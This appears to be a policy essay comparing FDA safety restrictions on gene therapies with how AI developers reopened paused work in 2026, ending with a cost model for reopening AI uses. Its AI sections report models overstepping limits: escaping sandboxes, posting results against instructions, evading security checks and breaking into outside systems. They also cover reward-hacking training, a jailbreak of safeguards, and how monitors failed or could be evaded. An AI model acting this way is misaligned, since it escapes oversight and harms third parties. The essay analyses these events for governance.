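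Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that gradually destroys muscle, almost always in boys. Elevidys, a treatment made by Sarepta Therapeutics, uses a modified virus to deliver a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack. The FDA first approved it in 2023 for children aged four and five, and widened the approval in 2024. In March and June 2025, two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment. Sarepta then stopped shipments for patients who could not walk but continued to supply those who could.

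The wider halt lasted only a week:

- On 18 July 2025, the FDA suspended trials of Sarepta's experimental treatments for another muscle disease and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, according to the patient organisation PPMD (2025). The agency was concerned about three deaths that seemed to involve liver failure, in people who had received either Elevidys or an experimental treatment using the same type of virus.
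- On 21 July, the company agreed to stop, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Death of 8-year-old not tied to Sarepta gene therapy*.
- On 28 July, the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. It had concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy was unrelated to Elevidys, as Duchenne UK's *FDA in US removes voluntary hold of ELEVIDYS for ambulatory patients* and Becker's Hospital Review reported.
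- On 14 November, the FDA (2025) added its most prominent warning, about liver failure, and limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who could still walk.

Patients who could not walk were still excluded in the autumn of 2026. They make up about half of all people with Duchenne, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment*, and their disease is more advanced. Sarepta's head of research said they face "profound unmet need and fewer treatment options". They would have been the first to get the treatment back if the order had been based on greatest need.

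The patients at lower risk regained access first, and the evidence of benefit was also stronger for them. Both deaths that the FDA attributed to Elevidys were in boys who could not walk. For that group, the drug had only an accelerated approval, which depended on a further trial to confirm that the treatment helped.

The July reversal also owed more to evidence than the alosetron decision had. The FDA had investigated a particular death and ruled out the product as its cause. Families were pressing for access too, and the agency called the patient community "an important voice", as quoted by CGTLive. But in the same statement it left the pause in place for patients who could not walk, so demand alone had not persuaded it to restore their access.

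Their access now depends largely on one small trial. In March 2026, Sarepta began recruiting about 25 patients who could not walk, to test whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, protects the liver. Patients take sirolimus for 14 days before the infusion and for 12 weeks afterwards. Dosing had begun by April, and Sarepta (2026) described its goal as making Elevidys available to this group again. In January the company planned to release data by the end of the year, but by October analysts expected the data in the first half of 2027, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta could be ‘potential turnaround story’ with catalysts lined up into 2027*.

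The trial counts cases of acute liver injury, which is more common than liver failure and can come before it. The trial is too small to show directly that sirolimus prevents deaths. Even if none of 25 patients has liver failure, the true risk could be as high as 11 percent. Judging by the more than 1,200 patients of all kinds Sarepta had treated by March 2026, fatal liver failure is probably much rarer than that. If the FDA readmits these patients based on the results, it will be assuming that fewer injuries mean fewer deaths.

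Evidence about the patients who already have access has grown faster. In October 2026 the company presented two-year results from 25 boys aged 8 to 12 who could walk. They had kept more of their movement than similar untreated boys. None had died from the treatment, although three liver-related events occurred within 60 days. The untreated boys came from outside the trials, so differences between the groups could explain some of the apparent benefit.

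Sarepta has a commercial reason to study the excluded patients. Sales of Elevidys fell from $102.0 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $83.5 million in the third. Sarepta (2026) said third-quarter volumes were lower than a year earlier because of the narrower label.

### Skysona and the missing donor

Skysona treats cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the brain's white matter and can quickly kill a child. Doctors use a newer lentiviral vector to add a working gene to the patient's own blood stem cells. In September 2022 the FDA approved Skysona for boys aged 4 to 17 with early, active disease. The agency already knew that 3 of the 67 boys in the trials had developed myelodysplasia, and the original label carried a prominent warning about blood cancer. The label still allowed treatment of boys who had a matched donor, according to BioSpace's *FDA Restricts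 Patient Pool for Bluebird’s Skysona Amid Safety Concerns*.

By July 2025, doctors had diagnosed blood cancers in 10 of the same 67 boys, or 15 percent, and one boy had died from treatment for his cancer. The rate had more than tripled because the cancers took 14 months to 10 years to appear. Its exact 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 26 percent, which overlaps with the interval of 12 to 54 percent for the older vectors in X-SCID.

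The FDA's response did depend on whether a boy had a matched donor. After its first warning in November 2024, the FDA told doctors to consider a transplant carefully before using Skysona in a boy with a suitable matched donor. In the July 2025 label, the FDA approved the treatment only for boys "without an available human leukocyte antigen (HLA)-matched donor". Human leukocyte antigens are the proteins that determine tissue type.

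When the FDA (2025) announced the change on 7 August, it said that only patients without suitable alternatives should receive Skysona. That condition is slightly different, since a boy without a matched donor might still have a half-matched one. Unlike the 2003 advice on X-SCID, the Skysona label does not require him to try that transplant first. Nine of the 10 boys with cancer later had a donor transplant to treat it. Gene therapy had therefore not spared them a transplant, and most of the boys with cancer could find a donor of some kind when they had to.

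European regulators had set a similar condition from the start. Their approval covered only children without a matched sibling donor, according to The Pharma Letter's *bluebird bio gets EC approval for CALD gene therapy Skysona*. The new American rule also excludes boys who have a matched unrelated donor.

Boys who still qualify need monitoring for life. The FDA wants their blood counts checked at least every three months. It also wants them tested at least twice in the first year, and annually after that, for any one family of cells that is taking over. The manufacturer must also run a 15-year safety study. The condition about donors was unchanged in February 2026, when Orsini (2026), a specialty pharmacy, announced that it would distribute Skysona.

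### When did need decide, and when did risk?

| Medicine | What stopped | Who could receive it afterwards | Deciding test | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alosetron | All US sales, November 2000 to June 2002 | Women with severe disease whom other treatment had failed | Need | Special programme ended in 2023 |
| Natalizumab | All use, from February 2005 | Former trial participants, then patients taking no other immune drug, generally after other treatment had failed | Need and risk | Blood test for individual risk |
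| Elevidys | All US shipments for one week in July 2025, and longer for patients who could not walk | Patients who could walk | Risk | Trial in excluded patients began in 2026 |
| Skysona | Nothing, but the FDA narrowed its use in 2025 | Boys without a matched donor | Lack of an alternative | Condition unchanged in February 2026 |

When the FDA could not tell in advance which patients a medicine would harm, it relied on need and limited the medicine to people who had little else to try. Doctors had no test to identify the women who would develop colitis on alosetron, or the boys who would develop cancer after Skysona. With Elevidys, the agency could see a difference between the patients who had died and most of those who had not. A blood test made a similar distinction possible for natalizumab some years after the drug returned. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Elevidys is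 an imperfect example because the benefit was also less certain in the excluded group.

The FDA accepted more danger from a medicine when the disease was more severe. Alosetron, for irritable bowel syndrome, which is rarely fatal, was withdrawn partly because about 1 in 800 patients developed ischaemic colitis. Skysona, for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, which is often fatal, stayed on sale even though about one in seven patients developed blood cancer. But all the boys eligible for Skysona had the same deadly disease, so severity could not determine which of them should have it. That depended on what other treatments were available to them, as in the 2003 criteria for X-SCID.

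Some limits also enforced the patient criteria more strictly than others. The alosetron and natalizumab programmes controlled who could prescribe the drug, and natalizumab's programme, TOUCH, also followed each patient. The 2025 restrictions on Elevidys and Skysona only changed the label, and doctors may sometimes prescribe outside the approved use. Under both kinds of limit, patients who were allowed the drug still faced its hazard.

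Demand was the main reason alosetron returned in 2002, and evidence was the main reason its special programme ended in 2023. Natalizumab's return depended mainly on new safeguards, since the three known infections were no less worrying than before. A single finding about one death was enough to reopen access to Elevidys for the lower-risk group within a week.

Evidence for loosening a restriction is harder to get for the patients it excludes, because ordinary use produces no data about them. More than two decades of restricted alosetron use could not show how safe the drug would be in women with milder disease. Ordinary use would also produce no data about patients with Duchenne who cannot walk, so getting that evidence would take a separate trial.

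## What did AI developers reopen first after the pauses of 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, paused parts of their work on their most capable models because models had taken unauthorised actions. Most of the work restarted within weeks, generally after the company had added safeguards, and the activities that seemed most dangerous tended to stay paused longest. Neither company said it had reopened anything because someone urgently needed it. Only one pause cut off ordinary customers. The US government had forced that pause, and officials decided who regained access first.

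Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. In many of these tasks, the model works as an agent, running code and using other software with little supervision. Developers keep agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop them from reaching other systems.

### A long-running model returns to limited use

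The narrowest pause covered one model, which could work alone on a problem for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had allowed limited internal use of it. The model then got out of its sandbox and posted results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on an internal messaging service. In another task, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

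OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and made the model's actions easier for users to see. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can lead to a result nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

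To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines. OpenAI then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

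The replay could show that the safeguards would catch a repeat of earlier failures, but not that they would catch a new kind. That was a serious limitation, since OpenAI had paused access because its existing tests had missed these behaviours. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model does not always repeat its actions in a replay. Limited, monitored access partly made up for these weaknesses, as blood tests did in the reopened gene therapy trials.

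### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks in which they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI defined the pause by what a model could do during a task, regardless of the task's purpose, similarly to how the FDA had defined its 2003 hold by vector and target cell and not by disease.

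OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. On 7 August it also paused any internal work on Astra, its next major model, that did not meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cybersecurity capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

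The paused work came back in stages:

- OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way of running code "fairly quickly".
- It then examined each workload, meaning each training run, test or other computing job. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.
- By 18 August, the two-week pause was over and smaller-scale training and tests were running. Some Astra work met the strictest requirements, but many Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new secure environments first.
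- On 28 August, it restarted the largest run. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In August, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment research, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. Forkast also reported that Astra training had partly resumed, and described that training as lower-risk.

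The main requirements for restarting were stronger isolation from the internet and closer monitoring. The monitor inspects a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI required monitoring during all reinforcement learning and tests involving tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model was used with tools. Staff were supposed to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run it.

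The largest run restarted while some smaller ones were still waiting, so size alone did not determine the order. OpenAI did not explain why, but it may have added the new safeguards to the largest run sooner because that run mattered more to the company. If so, commercial or scientific priority also affected the order.

### Astra's release and its restricted cyber functions

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI nevertheless decided that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

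OpenAI set different terms for different uses of Astra. Most users would get a version that refuses dangerous cybersecurity requests, with monitors that can stop a task. The model refused a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considered higher-risk. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this access later through Daybreak Blue, a trusted access programme for defensive work.

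OpenAI published some of the evidence behind its decision. In tests where people or software tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse about one request in 12, though other safeguards might still have blocked those requests.

In another test, the models faced very hard security tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is less reassuring if it comes from few tests. By the rule of three, no attempts in 50 tests would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

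These restrictions hindered people with a legitimate need. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop defensive security work, and would cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run. Under the published terms, an urgent need alone would not have given a hospital's security team access to Astra's strongest functions.

### The September pause ended after 11 days

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026), reported that the pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service that gives outside developers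 access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites that summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) presented the decision mainly in that context, but OpenAI attributed it in its report to the incident of 20 September.

The incident exposed weaknesses in the safeguards that had allowed work to restart in August. The monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, Business Standard reported. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they took about five times as long as it allowed.

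OpenAI decided to restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. The model involved in the incident would not resume training, even though its scoring system had already penalised the behaviour. OpenAI instead planned a new training run with additional measures to keep the model to its task.

For the red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet, and that OpenAI fixed the problems before training resumed. The company said the agents had found no internet route that they could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors, which doesn't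 rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that the company used its strongest models for this work. If it did so before the restart, safety testing was probably the first tool-using work to resume, because OpenAI could not meet its own condition for restarting without that testing.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models together on 1 October, without internet access. It put the length of the pause at 11 days, counting from the incident on 20 September, but it had announced the wider halt only six days before the restart. It did not describe the restart publicly until 23 October. In August, OpenAI had reported resuming one kind of training before another, but it reported no such order this time.

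### Anthropic's tests and training environments

In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of the institute's tests. In all these tests, the models were deliberately running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

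According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, but not lower-risk ones. A training environment is a set of tasks, with accompanying software and scoring rules, used in reinforcement learning.

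Anthropic's own tests resumed after it had moved the high-risk ones to stronger sandboxes and added a classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for a particular kind of behaviour. This one blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. Outside tests resumed under a set of rules for evaluators:

- the sandbox should have no internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before every test;
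- the task must be solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to complete it;
- the instructions should state which systems and actions are off limits;
- a monitor should watch the model throughout and end the test if it goes out of bounds.

By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had restarted with a similar classifier. Some high-risk environments remained shut pending manual review by staff, and others pending a better classifier. Anthropic therefore sorted the environments first by danger, then by whether its safeguards could handle each one.

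Anthropic had some experimental evidence that flawed training environments were dangerous. Its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment supports removing such environments, but it cannot show that the environments Anthropic reopened didn't also reward cheating.

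An earlier freeze showed how difficult this sorting is. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in training too long. That spring, the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job.

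In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its pauses that summer were narrower than OpenAI's because they concerned particular tests and environments. Selected partners were using Mythos 5 without cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic was still drafting rules for these partners at the end of August and announced no pause in their access.

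### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was only for a small group of trusted partners doing defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. To make sure it complied, Anthropic cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its other models available (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

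A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). In a letter, members of Congress identify the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its legal basis and call the order a significant new use of the powers in that law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026).

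The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that less capable models could do the same, and later said its tests had confirmed this for the flaws in the report. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get, though it showed that someone could defeat the safeguards.

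Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) said his letter did not address the restrictions on Fable 5. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions were to regain access. Anthropic described them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

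Four days later, the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations.

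The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned before the one with more. This order makes sense if it depended on who the users were rather than how dangerous the model was, because a short list of known organisations was easier to approve than a worldwide public.

### Who decided that work could restart?

Except in the Fable 5 case, the companies set their own conditions for restarting and decided whether they had met them, without a ruling from any regulator or public committee. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge described OpenAI's August announcement as "the case for safety by press release". According to tbreak, she also questioned whether voluntary measures can be effective without government oversight. After the September pause, President Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

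Outside researchers could examine some of the work but could not approve or block a restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, said that during a pilot review earlier that year they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic planned an independent review by METR but resumed testing without waiting for it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

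The Commerce Department had the power to stop the use of Fable 5, but its procedure was less open than the FDA's in 2003. According to Anthropic, the department gave no specific account of the danger in its June order. The FDA had named the hazard and put its questions to a public meeting of advisers. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

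### Did urgent need let anything restart?

| Case | Danger of the activity | Safeguards in place | Identity of the user | Need for the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not used to set an order | Monitor caught more failures in a replay | Limited internal access only | Not a stated reason |
| OpenAI's July and August pauses | Astra and cybersecurity work faced the strictest rules | Isolation and monitoring for each workload | Not used | Safety research moved first |
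| GPT-6 Astra's release | Advanced cybersecurity functions restricted | Refusals and monitors | A few testers first, then Daybreak Blue | Not a stated reason |
| OpenAI's September pause | Covered only the most capable models | Gap closed, then red-teaming | Not used | Not a stated reason |
| Anthropic's tests and training | Some high-risk environments stayed shut | Classifiers and stronger sandboxes | Outside evaluators had to follow new rules | Not a stated reason |
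| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Did not decide the order | New classifier for Fable 5 | Approved US organisations first, for Mythos 5 | Possibly a factor for Mythos 5 |

The return of Mythos 5 comes closest to a decision based on need. Organisations that defend power grids or banks have more use for a strong cybersecurity model than most customers do, which may have helped them get onto the list. But Lutnick's stated reasons concerned risk. He wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he had also considered the danger of the model reaching the wrong people and found the safeguards appropriate. The government, not the developer, made the decision.

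In August, OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment research because of its purpose, and such research might help make the company's other work safe to resume. This research was first in line to move to the new secure environments, but it could not restart until it had moved. In 2003, by contrast, the FDA's advisers were willing to let children with no other treatment face a risk of leukaemia that they would not accept for other children with the same disease.

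The developers may rarely have had to consider urgent need, because most of their pauses affected internal research and left customers' services running. A delayed training run could postpone a future benefit, but it did not take away a tool that a hospital or power company was already using. The Fable 5 suspension did take away such a tool for 19 days, though customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

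## Is urgent need a good reason to reopen one use of an AI model before another?

Urgent need is a good reason to reopen one use of an AI model first if the danger lies in how people use the model. It is a much weaker reason if the danger comes from running or storing the model at all, because the urgent use then brings back most of the danger. The gene therapy trials of 2003 did not have this problem, because doctors could treat a child who had no other option without putting anyone else at risk of leukaemia.

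### What pause proposals leave open

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between an AI pause and a clinical hold. In the closest work, *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell ask whether governments should license the most advanced models roughly as the FDA licenses drugs. They conclude that this kind of regulation would fit AI's risks badly if governments applied it in a simple way. But they discuss permission before a release, whereas the FDA's advisers in 2003 had to decide how to restart trials the agency had already stopped.

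People who propose pauses have written more about what to stop than about how to restart it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month halt in AI development to allow time for safety measures. A deadline is easy to check, but it can pass without anyone having made the technology safer. A commentary from the National University of Singapore makes a related complaint about Anthropic's later call for a slowdown. It asks what alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, would have to achieve before development could resume.

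Most proposals leave some AI open, usually because it is less powerful. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, reports some agreement that governments would ban models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, such as that used for GPT-4. Smaller models and novel uses of new models would remain legal or go before an agency like the FDA. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) describes a similar limit as a way to keep the benefits of safe systems while holding back more powerful ones.

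The most detailed exemptions are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. That is slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them heavily.

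A technical body set up under the treaty could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general judged safe. Exempt projects might be allowed to exceed the ban's limits under supervision. The body could also pause a single training run or a whole class of runs. Medical technology is probably on the list partly because of its benefits, but an activity has to be safe to be exempt. The treaty's supporters have in mind systems built for a single purpose. A hospital could not get an exemption for a dangerous general model just by showing urgent need.

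Conditions for ending a pause also mostly concern safety. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer stop certain work whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that other developers stop related work, and that all resume only when they reach safety thresholds. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research has had years of success, experts agree that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place.

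Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares seven ways of deciding when to relax limits on frontier AI, and urgent need is not among them. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but a poor guide to whether the risk has fallen. Progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition Finke rates highly for accuracy, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent. Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the countries could not agree on conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

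Existing law gives even less guidance. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully explains when a stopped system may run again. Aviation regulators do have a procedure for returning grounded aircraft to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and lifted the ban in November 2020 with a directive that listed the corrections each aircraft needed before it flew again. These conditions concerned the repair, so an airline with urgent cargo could not get its aircraft back sooner.

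### Translating the 2003 test

In 2003, the advisers gave less weight to the severity of a disease than to what other treatments were available and how dangerous the new one was likely to be. For an AI model, the disease corresponds to the problem someone wants to solve, such as attacks on a hospital's computers. A severe problem is a reason to act, but not necessarily to use the paused model.

For AI, the counterpart of the half-matched transplant is the best method still available, which may be an older model or no AI at all. Pauses on the newest models usually leave older ones running. Finke assumes that a treaty would let people keep using systems at least as powerful as today's, and customers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 still had Anthropic's earlier models. Few uses of AI are therefore comparable to gene therapy for a child whose transplants have all failed.

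Suppose that an older model finds 80 of the 100 serious flaws in a hospital's software and the paused model would find 90. The argument for reopening depends on the 10 additional flaws. Those 10 could become much more important during the pause if attackers got hold of a model as strong as the paused one. For gene therapy patients, the alternative was a transplant, and other people's actions did not make it less likely to succeed.

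The type of cell corresponds to the model's autonomy and access to tools. Long-lived stem cells were riskier to modify than mature T cells. Similarly, a model that works for days with passwords and an internet connection has more time and more ways to cause damage than one that answers a question for a person to check. A regulator could reasonably set looser terms for a model used only to give answers that a person checks, whatever the question is about.

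The AI case is harder in one respect, because different uses of an AI model share the same model. Most of the 27 gene therapy trials outside SCID used other genes, which gave the advisers a reason to expect less danger from them. If an AI model breaks out of its sandbox during a programming task, that is evidence, though not proof, that it might do so during a medical one.

Consent is the hardest part to apply to AI. In the trials, a patient or parent agreed to the risk and the patient bore it. A hospital can accept the risk that an AI model will damage the hospital's own records, but it cannot accept on a foreign bank's behalf the risk that the model will attack the bank. A government can permit the use, but that is different from the people in danger agreeing to it, and some of them may live under another government.

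### The harm that every use shares

The difference between the two cases can be written as a formula. Suppose that a regulator opens some set of uses. Measured against keeping the model shut down, the net value of opening them is

V = Σ(B − h − e) − F

where the sum covers every use in the set, and

- B is the expected gain from a use over the best alternative;
- h is the expected harm to the user;
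- e is the expected external harm from that use, to people who neither use the model nor agreed to its risks;
- F is the expected harm that arises once anyone runs or stores the model at all.

If the regulator reopens no uses, V is zero. F includes the chance that someone steals a copy of the model from the developer's servers and the chance that the model escapes human control, whatever its task.

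The rule for choosing between gene therapy and a transplant is a special case. A child should enter the trial when s(1 − rd) > a, which is the same as

(s − a) − srd > 0.

Here s − a, the gain over the best alternative, corresponds to B, and srd, the chance of dying from leukaemia caused by the treatment, corresponds to h. There is no e or F because both were close to zero. Leukaemia is not infectious, the virus could not multiply, and stored vials of it gave nobody cancer. The FDA could therefore decide about each trial separately, and doctors could do the same for each child.

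An invented example shows what changes when F is large. The units are arbitrary.

| Use | B | h | e | B − h − e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cyber defence | 45 | 1 | 14 | 30 |
| Medical research | 50 | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| General office agents | 30 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

Hospital cyber defence is the most urgent of the three uses. The office agents have the smallest net value because older models already do much of their work, and because many customers would connect them to email and payment systems. The next table gives the total value of opening different sets of uses for four values of F.

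| Uses opened | F = 0 | F = 35 | F = 60 | F = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cyber defence only | 30 | −5 | −30 | −60 |
| Medical research only | 40 | 5 | −20 | −50 |
| Both of these | 70 | 35 | 10 | −20 |
| All three | 80 | 45 | 20 | −10 |

When F is zero, as in gene therapy, every use is worth opening and the regulator can start with the most urgent. When F is 35, opening only the most urgent use does more harm than good, because all of F counts against that one use. When F is 60, neither hospital defence nor medical research is worth opening alone, but the two together are. When F is 90, the model should stay shut down.

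Tiers can still reduce the external harm. If unrestricted internet access raised e for the office agents from 15 to 35, their contribution would fall from 10 to −10, and the regulator would do better to keep them closed. But closing them would not reduce F while the hospital was using the model.

### How one urgent use can let in the rest

Suppose that F is 90 and officials open hospital cyber defence anyway because of an emergency. The total is now −60. A drug company then applies to use the model. Officials reason that the hospital use has already brought back the risks in F, so they count medical research as a gain of 40 and, later, office agents as a gain of 10. Each decision raises the total, first to −20 and then to −10, but the emergency has still led officials to open three uses that are together worse than keeping the model shut down.

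Officials are right to ignore F at the later steps if a shutdown cannot undo the harm, as when thieves have already copied the model. But if F is mostly a risk that recurs every month the model runs, shutting everything down would avoid the remaining risk. Officials should therefore compare each new application with closing all the uses, as well as with leaving the current ones open.

Only the harm that reopening adds should count towards F. A pause may cut off customers while the developer keeps the trained model and its own staff go on using it. Much of the harm can then still happen during the pause, and reopening one urgent use adds little to it. When Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it still had the trained model, so the pause could not remove the risk that the model would be stolen.

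An urgent exemption is hardest to justify when a pause has kept developers from training the model, because granting it would create all of F. Scher and colleagues want governments to act before there is a model that could cause a catastrophe when someone runs it. Once there is one, they argue, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more invasive measures.

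Officials would also have to estimate F, and tests may not help much. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10 percent chance passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20 percent chance passes eight times in ten, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them. Such tests are better at identifying a very dangerous system. Bostrom still finds them useful, because a decision-maker who responds to the results does better than one who fixes a launch date in advance.

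Urgency is also different from the size of the benefit. Suppose a review in three months will produce better estimates of e and F. Waiting might forfeit 15 of the 45 units of benefit from hospital cyber defence, because attacks are already under way, but only 1 of the 50 from medical research, because a new drug takes years to reach patients anyway. Medical research has the larger total benefit, but hospital defence has the stronger case for an early decision. An early decision can save only those 15 units, which officials should weigh against the additional harm over those three months.

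### Reasons to treat uses differently

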